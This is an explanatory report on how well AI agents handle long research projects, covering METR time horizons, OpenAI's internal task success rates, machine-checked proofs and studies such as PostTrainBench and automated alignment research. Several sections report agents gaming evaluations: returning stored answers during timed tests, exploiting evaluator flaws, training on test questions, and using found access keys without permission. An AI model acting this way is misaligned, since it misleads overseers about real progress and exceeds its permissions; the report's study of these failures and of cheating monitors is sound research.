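An agent can preserve such details by writing them in a file outside the context and reading them later. In *ASIWorld* (2026), agents had to survive in a simulated world. Most eventually recovered when the system reported an error, but they were worse at remembering details without a reminder. A running count of their progress helped them get through long repetitive jobs, but they tended to forget small final steps that the count didn't cover.

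OpenAI's researchers already use teams of agents, which divide the work so that no single context has to hold everything. In the three-week project, one agent could keep the plan while others ran experiments and another looked for mistakes. Wang and colleagues judged that many of the failures in their study could have been caught by independent checkers who read the evidence the agents had neglected. Returning an agent to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

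## How long are the tasks that AI completes today?

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports METR's estimate that public models have a 50% time horizon of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. In October, OpenAI's agents working alone finished fewer than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Both figures can be right, because METR and OpenAI gave agents different kinds of tasks, and timed and scored them differently. These differences help show how much of the agents' difficulty comes from the length of a task.

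### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the time horizon as a measure of how difficult a task an AI model can complete. A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for 27 hours. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's staff estimate a horizon in four steps:

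1. They pay professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, it counts as a four-hour task. Where they have no reliable times, they use expert estimates or times from quality checks.
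2. They choose a harness for the model, adjust it on a small set of practice tasks, and then have the agent attempt each test task six times.
3. They look for reward hacking with language models and keyword searches, and several people review the suspicious runs.
4. They fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.

In its simplest form, the curve gives a chance of success of 1/(1 + (t/T)^b) on a task of length t, where T is the 50% horizon and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is T × 0.25^(1/b), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if b is 1 and a sixteenth if b is 0.5.

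METR counts work as one long task only if people couldn't easily split it up. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks rather than a single long one. A typical long task is debugging a complex system where each repair exposes a new fault and finding the next repair depends on remembering what the last one changed.

### METR's results in November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached 27 hours 20 months later, an average doubling time of 4.2 months. That is slightly slower than METR's figure, but METR changed the tasks in between, so the difference doesn't mean much. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

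METR added harder tasks to its collection in January 2026 because the old ones had become too easy for the models. Most of the tasks used to estimate the original time horizons took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR used the enlarged collection to re-estimate the horizons of 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals. But by February the strongest models were already close to completing the enlarged collection too.

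When a model completes almost every task, its estimated 50% time horizon depends on a few results from the longest ones. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In May, METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The 27-hour figure comes from newer tasks, so that warning doesn't apply to it directly, but tasks of this length are expensive to build in large numbers. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

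Witkin's more fundamental objection in *Against the METR graph* is that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed too few people, in a biased sample. If those people took twice as long as they should have on every task, correcting the timings would halve every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. The objection about timing therefore casts more doubt on the 27-hour horizon than on the 3.6-month doubling time, unless the timings are worse for long tasks than for short ones.

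The tasks' lack of realism is harder to dismiss. METR's original tasks are all scored automatically and involve no other agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few have severe consequences for a mistake. METR acknowledges these differences from real work and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Agents also do much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. An agent might write code that passes every test but that no engineer would accept into a shared codebase.

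In November, METR also reported on tasks that are hard to score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's employees considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues did find that models were improving on these tasks. But designing a useful evaluation is part of a frontier lab's ordinary work, and a 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks is weak evidence of how soon agents will be able to do it.

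### Why is the 80% horizon so much shorter?

If a model failed at a constant rate throughout a task, its 80% horizon would be 0.32 times as long as its 50% horizon, but the measured ratios are lower. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Its ratio was therefore 0.09.

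METR estimated an 80% horizon of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model from early 2026. METR first posted its warning about measurements above 16 hours on the day it added this model, so the model's 50% horizon was probably at least 16 hours, and the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon was probably no more than about 0.25. If a model had a 50% horizon of 27 hours, its 80% horizon would be almost nine hours under a constant failure rate, but only about two and a half hours if the ratio were as low as Opus 4.5's.

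With a ratio this low, an agent fails more of the short tasks than it would if its failure rate were constant, so something other than length must be causing many of its failures.

METR found that GPT-5, a model from 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance of success on every attempt, it would have succeeded in all six on only about 1.6% of the tasks and failed in all six on another 1.6%.

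GPT-5 probably lacked some knowledge or skill that the failed tasks required, because random slips, such as a mistyped setting, would not make it fail the same tasks on every attempt. It may have planned poorly, if it chose the same bad plan each time, or it may have been unfamiliar with an obscure piece of software. Either way, Dehghani's explanation that small errors multiply over many steps can't account for most of these failures.

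### How often do agents succeed at a lab's real work?

OpenAI estimated in November that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers actually gave these tasks to agents, so they include the unclear requests and half-documented code that METR leaves out.

Success also varied widely by type of work. OpenAI's report, iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* give the following rates. Some categories are broader than others and may overlap.

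| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models for users | 25% |

Agents succeed 54 percentage points more often at monitoring than at work on the code that runs finished models, whereas doubling the length of a task, from two-to-four hours to four-to-eight, lowered success by only 11 points. Tasks of different kinds also differ in length, which could explain part of the 54-point gap. But if success kept falling with length at the rate OpenAI's two groups suggest, the coding tasks would have to be about forty times as long as the monitoring tasks to explain all of it. Agents also managed to launch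 a training run only about a third of the time, though that doesn't seem to require much long-range planning either.

All these rates depend on who decides what counts as success. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes and left out the uncertain ones. If researchers tend to notice obvious successes and failures, the tasks it counted may not be typical. TechRadar also reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

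Google published a similar chart when it released its Gemini Argon model, though for only one period. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses it to calculate that Google's agents have an 80% horizon of about nine minutes. Anthropic has reported success rates for its employees' coding sessions, but Naam complains that it has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's. Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate a comparable horizon without success rates for tasks of different lengths.

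### Are the horizons inside labs only minutes long?

Naam, who thinks the popular charts badly exaggerate what AI can do, puts the 80% horizon of OpenAI's agents at 16 minutes. That figure is generous because it allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Naam compares it with a rule of thumb that every five-point gain on Epoch AI's capability index doubles a model's 80% horizon on METR's tasks. Under this rule, the horizons should be roughly nine hours at OpenAI and six hours at Google, which are 33 and 41 times Naam's figures. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than such extrapolations predict.

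OpenAI's percentages give some support to this. If the two-to-four-hour tasks typically take 2.8 hours, the four-to-eight-hour tasks typically take 5.7 hours, and success follows a curve like METR's, the October rates imply a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The same calculation for March gives 51 minutes and 13 minutes. The 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, a rate of one doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely changed.

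The 80% figures are very sensitive to small changes in the success rates, though, because neither group of tasks had a rate near 80%. If the October rates had been 48% and 33% instead of 46% and 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 34 minutes. With 44% and 37%, it would have been under four minutes. The 50% horizon would have stayed between 1.6 and 2.6 hours. Naam used more of OpenAI's data than these two groups, so the 16-minute figure should be more stable, but a comparison at 50% is still much more reliable.

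Part of the gap between METR and the labs comes from whose speed is used to time a task. METR's contractors are skilled but new to the project, so METR compares them to a new hire or freelancer. An engineer who wrote the training code could find a fault in it in 20 minutes, while a contractor might first need three hours to learn how the code works. Naam mentions an estimate that experts can be up to ten times as fast as METR's timings. Dividing the predicted nine and six hours by ten gives 53 and 37 minutes, which are still three to four times the horizons Naam found. At METR's doubling rate, that gap equals six or seven months of progress.

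A full tenfold correction might be too large. OpenAI estimated how long its tasks would take a person instead of timing anyone. If the estimates are for a typical skilled programmer rather than the engineer who knows the code, they are closer to METR's timings than the correction assumes.

Impossible requests distort an 80% horizon more than a 50% one. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate, but one request in ten is too vague for anyone to complete. To succeed 80% of the time, the agent must complete 89% of the other requests, which nearly halves its 80% horizon. Its 50% horizon falls by only 15%. If one request in five were impossible, the agent would have to complete all the others to reach 80%. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, but a small error in the estimated share of impossible requests would change the result a lot.

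Missing context is different because it makes agents worse at real work, as well as making the comparison unfair. A researcher who asks an agent to "rerun last week's test with the new data" may have discussed the test and the data only in conversations the agent had no access to. A newly hired engineer would also fail at this, or would have to ask. If the lab wrote more down or taught agents to ask questions, the agent would complete longer tasks at work without being any better at planning.

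OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, iXBT reports. For example, an agent in June might complete 90% of routine 15-minute jobs and 50% of awkward ones. If four in five of its jobs are routine, it succeeds 82% of the time. By October it might complete 95% of the routine jobs and 65% of the awkward ones, so researchers give it more awkward jobs, until they make up half its work. Its overall success rate then falls to 80%, although it has become better at both kinds of job. A change like this could explain why OpenAI's 80% horizon grew so slowly. The mix could also have changed in the other direction, if researchers stopped delegating jobs they had learned agents do badly.

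OpenAI could separate the agents' progress from changes in the mix of requests by saving a sample of March's requests, with the code and files as they were then, and giving them to each new model. This would also show whether newer models fail on the same tasks as older ones. It would test Naam's claim about growth more fairly than a monthly average of the tasks people delegated.

Naam is right that a horizon of many hours on METR's tasks should not be read as describing an agent's usual work in a lab. But an agent can be valuable well short of 80% reliability if people can quickly recognise its failures. When OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answers were 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The respondents did not actually have to give anything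 up, but people would hardly give such answers about a tool that was useful only for quarter-hour jobs.

The short horizons are also evidence against the idea that long-horizon planning is the main thing missing. If agents fail at one in five jobs that take a person 16 minutes, those failures can't have much to do with planning over days or weeks. A lab would first have to find out why agents fail at short jobs. The causes may include vague requests, unfamiliar tools and missing context.

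### What do runs lasting many days show?

In mathematics, agents have worked productively for more than a week. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians proved it in the 1990s, but the proof was so long and intricate that no one had put all of it in a form a computer could check. Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof in September 2026. The company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher.

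A month later, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by Axiom's staff, completed the computer-checked proof in 24 days. They also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

A time horizon measures how long a task would take a person, so agents running for 11 or 24 days doesn't demonstrate a horizon of that length. Either project would have taken a person far longer. But both consist largely of smaller proofs that different agents can work on at the same time, and METR excludes work that people can easily split up. The projects are probably somewhere between METR's two examples, because the small proofs are separate but have to fit together. A badly chosen definition on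 day 2 can make hundreds of later proofs harder.

The checking also prevents small errors from building up. Suppose a proof has 1,000 parts and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. Without checking, the whole proof has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being right. If a computer rejects every wrong attempt, even an agent that gets each part right only half the time can keep trying, and it will finish after about 2,000 attempts on average. Several agents can share the attempts, and a failure on one part doesn't affect the others.

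This only works if every part is provable and the agent has some chance of proving it. If one of the 1,000 statements is false, the agent could try to prove it forever, so someone has to notice and change the plan. A proof checker can't determine whether a statement is worth proving or whether its formal version means what mathematicians intended. In both projects, people had chosen the goal, and an existing human proof supplied much of the plan.

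No such proof existed for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, until Claude and the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it in November 2026. AI's contribution to long mathematical work now goes well beyond translating known proofs. Alpöge helped guide the approach, so the case doesn't show what Claude would have planned alone. But it is strong evidence against the claim that AI can only follow routes people have already found.

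Zvi's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The original had passed the check despite being more than 200 times longer than necessary. An agent that plans inefficiently can still finish if a checker rejects its mistakes and it has enough computing power. In that setting, better planning mostly saves time and money.

AI research rarely has a checker this good. A proof checker gives the same answer every time, usually within minutes, while a test of a new training method may occupy thousands of chips for a week and show an improvement that is due to chance. Agents can already work for days on the AI research tasks that come closest to having such a checker, such as AlphaEvolve's search for faster code.

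## Where do agents fail when they are given a whole research project?

Success rates on separate tasks don't show what happens when an agent runs a project from start to finish. In 2026, several groups gave agents an open-ended goal in AI research, such as training a small model to do better on a benchmark, and studied the whole attempt. The agents could usually write code that ran. They were worse at abandoning an approach that had stopped working, telling real improvements from false ones, and coming up with anything new.

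### Which part of the work goes wrong?

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 36 tasks, ranging from developing small models to writing low-level code for graphics chips. In each task, the agent had 2 to 12 hours to improve a working but deliberately poor solution. An automatic evaluator scored the result from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the starting version and an expert's solution. Each model tried every task three times, for a total of 756 runs. Running the models cost about $100,000, including follow-up experiments.

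Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with an average score of 0.74. The weakest model was 0.24 points behind on average, but 0.12 behind when Li and colleagues counted only each model's best of three attempts. Weaker models can often find a good solution, but less reliably.

To locate the failures, Li and colleagues calculated three more scores from the record of each run:

- **Framing** measures how high the agent's best result climbs and how early it gets there. The models scored 0.47 to 0.61.
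- **Execution** measures whether the agent's changes run and give correct results. The models scored 0.88 to 0.97.
- **Feedback control** measures whether the agent keeps its best result and recovers when a change makes things worse. The models scored 0.77 to 0.93.

Agents score lowest on framing, but it isn't necessarily their weakest ability. The framing score drops when a task is hard, even if the agent chooses the best direction available, and when a good idea takes a long time to program. Agents can score well on execution more easily because a change that runs counts as a success even if it's useless.

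Differences between kinds of task are more informative. On the graphics-chip tasks, agents struggled to find improvements but rarely lost the ones they found. Model development is the closest of the four kinds of task to building a successor. On those tasks, nearly every change ran (agents' highest execution score, 0.99), but agents often failed to keep their progress (their lowest feedback control score, 0.74).

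Some agents also explored very little. Gemini 3.1 Pro tested between two and three versions per run on average, and its first version scored 84% as high as its best. Opus 4.7 tested almost twelve, and closed about half the gap between its first version's score and a perfect score.

Li and colleagues then tested whether agents learn from their own work. They interrupted runs about halfway and restarted the agent with its current solution but without its history, notes or code comments. For six of the seven models, the next version scored on average 0.04 to 0.15 points lower than when the agent kept its notes. But notes occasionally did harm by preserving a wrong conclusion or keeping the agent on a mediocre solution.

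Lessons from one task could also mislead an agent on another. Opus 4.7 had learned to speed up a program by storing answers for reuse, and spent six rounds trying this on a task whose inputs rarely repeated. Gemini 3.1 Pro drew a worse lesson on a task to calculate digital fingerprints faster. It calculated the answer during the warm-up and returned the stored copy during the timed test. Its best score rose by 0.62, although its code calculated fingerprints no faster than before.

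The agents rarely produced original ideas. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 classify each model's best solution to each task, then reviewed by hand the ones it labelled novel. Only three of the 252 solutions were novel, while 16 exploited a flaw in the evaluator. The largest group, 111 solutions, combined well-known techniques. This is weak evidence that agents can't have new ideas, because the tasks rewarded high scores rather than novelty. An engineer with a 12-hour deadline would probably use well-known techniques too, and the study had no human attempts for comparison.

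### Why do agents stick with their first approach?

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) sets a more open project. The agent receives a small model that has only been pretrained. It has ten hours on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip, to raise the model's score on a chosen benchmark, and it has to find the data, pick a training method and write all the code. The study used four small models and seven benchmarks, covering mathematics, coding, science, health advice and other subjects.

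The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the small models' average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The versions that the models' developers had post-trained averaged 51.1%. The developers had used thousands of chip-hours, but they also had to make their models good at everything. An agent can concentrate on one benchmark, and this was sometimes enough to beat the developers' version. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% at calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's version.

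The original models scored an average of 18.1% without any training when the prompt included a few worked examples. Much of the agents' improvement may therefore have come from teaching the models how to format an answer.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 made a planning mistake and then recovered. The agent began training a model on about 203,000 examples, and the job timed out after nearly six hours with 38% of the work done. A rough estimate of the training speed would have saved more than half of the agent's time. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, found a missing file that was stopping its tests, and raised the model's score on short programming problems from 0% to 37%.

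Agents rarely reconsider their method, according to *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The paper analyses 1,338 PostTrainBench runs, separating an agent's strategy from its execution. Strategy means the training algorithm, the data source and the training stages. Execution covers everything else, such as settings, data formats and code fixes.

If V* is the best score that any strategy could reach, V*(s₁) is the best that the agent's first strategy could reach, and V is what the agent actually got, then an agent that never changes strategy falls short by

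V* − V = (V* − V*(s₁)) + (V*(s₁) − V).

Suppose the best strategy could reach 85% and the agent's strategy could reach 70%, but the agent reached 65%. Better execution could add at most 5 points, and the other 15 would require a different strategy.

Agents changed strategy between one training run and the next only 74 times out of 3,557 (2.1%). Their first choice of strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually adjusted all of the model's weights, while OpenAI's Codex usually adjusted a small part of them, whatever the benchmark. An agent with a good strategy should keep it, but agents seldom switched even on AIME, a mathematics competition where their scores stayed near zero.

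Lim and colleagues then tried to get Opus 4.6 to change its approach, using one small model and three benchmarks (AIME, school mathematics and short programming problems). They gave it a journal of its experiments, a library of training advice, and another agent that diagnosed its results. The average score rose from 33% to 49%. Opus accepted all 22 of the diagnosing agent's suggestions about execution and none of its 21 suggestions about strategy. On the programming problems, it tried 14 versions of the same method in a row. It wrote the code for reinforcement learning, which the diagnosing agent had repeatedly recommended, but never ran it.

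A person who reviewed the plan before training could get the agent to start with a different strategy, but the agent then stuck to that one. An instruction partway through worked better. Lim and colleagues took one run on each of three benchmarks, went back to a point in the middle, and told the agent to switch to a method they named. Given the same remaining time, the agent scored higher than it had in the original run on all three benchmarks, including by 17 points on school mathematics. When they asked it to reconsider without naming an alternative, it kept its existing strategy every time.

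Lim and colleagues conclude that agents fail to decide to drop a strategy and try another. Revising a plan as results come in is part of long-horizon planning, so this is some of the best evidence for the "planning" reading of Dehghani's claim. However, the researchers chose both when to switch and what to switch to. Some of the gain may come from their knowledge of a better method, which is closer to research judgement than to planning. A test that told the agent to switch but let it pick the new method would help separate the two.

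Lim and colleagues also overrate the agents' execution. They call the agents reliable executors, but could verify that training had started in only 900 of the 1,338 runs. The journal, advice and diagnoses raised the score on programming problems by 31 points without any change of strategy. That is more than the largest gain from switching strategies, although the switched runs had only part of their time left after the switch.

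Other experiments suggest that agents can change course when given a different harness. Li and colleagues had an AI system improve the harness of LongCat-2.0, one of the weaker models in their study. The new version included a reminder after every five saved changes to check whether progress had stalled and, if so, to try a bigger change. On one task, the agent responded by rewriting its Python program in C, a faster language, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. The reminder included a specific response to a stall, whereas the request that failed in Lim and colleagues' test was only to think again. But the improved harness had no clear benefit on unrelated kinds of task.

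*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) explains that newer systems have also raised PostTrainBench scores by adding structure around the agent. AutoTrainess, for example, has explicit steps for planning, data preparation, training, evaluation and record-keeping. *TrainExplorer* (2026) points out that AutoTrainess uses human expertise about training, so a better score doesn't show that the agent learned to plan by itself.

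It is unclear how well the findings about Opus 4.6 apply to current models. Lim and colleagues also tried Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5, but kept the older model because the newer ones either gave erratic results or contaminated their training data, for example with test questions. Newer models may switch strategy more readily, but Lim and colleagues did not measure this.

### Can agents improve code that experts have already tuned?

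The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. Improving the current record is much harder than improving deliberately poor code, because contributors have already found the easy speedups.

METR (2026) used the contest to measure an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

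METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each record. It concluded that people need very roughly 16 hours, or $2,500, to make training 1% faster. An agent's expenditure horizon is therefore the budget of B dollars at which it makes training B/2,500% faster, the same speed-up people would achieve for that money.

METR gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips, and up to five days to work. The models started from the March 2026 training record of about 86 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, had a horizon of $0 because their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5, with about 1% and a horizon of $2,300. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human work would have made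 training about 4% faster.

The horizons depend heavily on how much a 1% speed-up costs people. If it cost only $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 would be $120, and if it cost $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400. The agents spent most of their money on experiments, many of them probably unnecessary. METR thinks a better harness would make the same speed-ups cheaper but wouldn't lead to much bigger ones.

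The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of the agents' ideas but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, largely by adjusting the same few settings. It also stopped updating part of the network just before the model reached the target, which the maintainer would have rejected as too specific to this contest. Its best idea was to rewrite the data-loading code, after it found from the timings in its own logs that loading was slowing the training down.

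In METR's interviews, human contributors to this contest said that most of their time also went into ideas that failed. One spent about 20 hours tinkering on a single record before finding a promising sign. But people's successful ideas were more often changes to the model's design or the underlying software than agents' were, and such changes are more likely to help with other models.

These results are old. METR published them in July and does not appear to have updated them since. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* noted that they left out Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The best horizon rose from $0 to $3,300 between the 2025 models and Opus 4.8, so current agents may do considerably better. METR also tested agents working alone, so the results may understate how much agents can help a person.

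### When do agents beat researchers?

Agents look much stronger when the starting point leaves more to improve. In Anthropic's test of training code, Claude sped the code up about 52 times, compared with 4 times for a skilled person working for four to eight hours. The best agent on NanoGPT achieved a 1.5% improvement on code that people had been tuning for almost two years. In both cases, people set the goal and decided how to measure it.

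Anthropic also gave agents the open AI safety problem of how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. People will face a similar difficulty if they eventually have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the percentage of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing.

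The agents had far more time than the researchers, ten times as many hours if the researchers worked 40 hours each. With a comparable amount of time, the researchers might have recovered more of the gap. The researchers' week would have cost $12,000 at the $150 an hour METR assumed for NanoGPT, so the agents weren't cheap by comparison. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed all the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

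A larger study of AI safety research, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), tested whether agents could train bad behaviour out of models. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. Five agents worked on each kind for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each method they tried could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

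Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method for the same benchmarks. Their ideas covered seven of the ten kinds of misbehaviour. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' method was the best of roughly 150 that were scored. The result does show that agents can find good methods quickly when they can test and discard many others.

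People had decided nearly everything except the method. They chose the misbehaviour, the benchmarks and the training budget, prohibited copying answers from stronger models, and rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents' methods still worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large, so the methods did more than teach models to pass particular tests.

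These agents were also more flexible than the ones Lim and colleagues studied. They usually converged on one training method for each kind of misbehaviour, but for two kinds they switched to another when it performed better. Each attempt began in a fresh session, with a short file of earlier results and a shared leaderboard instead of a long record of the agent's work. Lim and colleagues suspect that a growing record makes agents less likely to consider changing strategy, and this setup would reduce that problem. But the agents also used a newer model and could test far more methods, so the setup may not fully explain their flexibility.

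In a separate test, closer to a model building its successor, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The early version had received some safety training, but not most of what Anthropic normally provides. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 raised that version's score on an automated safety audit to 65%, using only about 2,400 training examples. The released model scored 72%.

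That is a better result on a production model than Anthropic's earlier supervision project achieved, but it has limits. Sonnet 5 could change only the data, not the training method. It also chose its best attempt using the same kind of audit that produced the 65%, which may make the result look better than it is. The audit covered the ten kinds of misbehaviour in the study, not everything Anthropic's safety training is meant to achieve. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

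The eight-day experiment at Weco AI, in which AIDE² improved the harness of a research agent, also succeeded with much of the project fixed in advance. Srikanth and colleagues chose the practice tasks, the budget and the rule for accepting a rewrite. The original agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution. The successful rewrites gave it new ways to choose what to work on next and better ways to compress and manage its memory. Some of agents' difficulty in changing course can therefore be fixed in the software around the model. However, an earlier version did better than the final agent on two of the four outside benchmarks, so a higher score on the practice tasks did not always mean a better research agent.

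In all of these successes, people provided a score that agents could check many times. The safety agents could test one method after another because each took only about half an hour to train. Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect slower progress on problems that appear only after an AI system has worked for days, because each test would take much longer.

### Sorting the failures by cause

The studies describe failures in different terms, but most of the failures fit one of five causes. The last column gives an assessment of whether better planning would have avoided them.

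| Cause | Examples | Would better planning help? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor plan | Starting a training job too long for the time limit; trying 14 versions of one method while ignoring advice to change it | Yes |
| Failed step | Code that doesn't build; a missing file that stops the tests | Rarely |
| Lost track | Repeating experiments that the agent's own journal lists as failures; finishing with a worse version than one it already had | Partly, but better notes and saved versions may be enough |
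| False success | Mistaking noise for a speed-up; training on test questions; returning a stored answer during a timed test | Only if the plan includes checks that the agent can't fool |
| Weak idea | Adjusting the same few settings hundreds of times; reusing a trick where it can't work | Not unless the agent can also think of something better |

These studies can't show which cause is the most common, because they count different things. How often steps fail also varies greatly between models. In Li and colleagues' runs, GPT-5.5 had build errors in under 1% of its rounds and Gemini 3.1 Pro in almost 18%. Agents usually repair such errors, so a high error rate may slow a project without ruining it. DeepSeek V4 Pro had more trouble keeping track of its progress, and its final versions averaged only 80% of its best score. A harness could prevent most of that loss by saving the best version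 and restoring it at the end.

False success is especially dangerous for full automation because it raises the agent's score. Rank and colleagues caught agents training on the test questions, submitting models that somebody else had post-trained, and using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found cheating in 2.4% of the methods their agents tried. In most of those cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score through random variation. People had hidden some of the test data and used other models to monitor for cheating, and none of the cheating attempts became a reported result. In a project without those precautions, an agent could spend weeks building on an improvement that wasn't real.

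Poor plans and weak ideas are the hardest to tell apart. If an agent keeps adjusting one method when it knows of a better one, its plan is poor. Opus 4.6, for example, left its reinforcement learning code unused. If the agent knows of nothing better, the problem is weak ideas. The NanoGPT agents may have had either problem. They had thousands of dollars left when they began adjusting settings, but METR's records of what they tried can't show whether they had thought of anything more ambitious.

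Few of these failures required a long project. The PostTrainBench projects lasted ten hours, and the agents typically settled on a strategy before they had seen any results. The safety agents worked productively for up to 48 hours and AIDE² for eight days, both guided by frequent scores. In these experiments, the length of a project matters less than whether the agent can find out that it is going wrong and whether it then changes its approach.

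## Is the missing skill planning, or judging which ideas are worth trying?

Anthropic's account of what Claude still lacks differs from Dehghani's. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argues that Claude can often work out how to reach a goal but is much worse than people at choosing one. People still have better research taste, meaning they are better at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. If Anthropic is right, an agent could flawlessly plan a six-month project that isn't worth doing.

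Many other researchers at least partly agree. According to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI found in November 2026 that agents struggle with research judgement, but also with planning experiments. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two six-day projects in which agents proposed directions that experts found impressive, then dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. Those agents trusted the wrong results, and planning further ahead wouldn't obviously have helped.

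In The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, Jakub Pachocki describes OpenAI's plan for a full AI researcher by 2028 but says "you still want people in charge and setting the goals". People may keep that job because they want control, so this doesn't prove that AI can't do it. Comparing models' choices with people's gives better evidence.

### Can Claude choose a better next step than a researcher?

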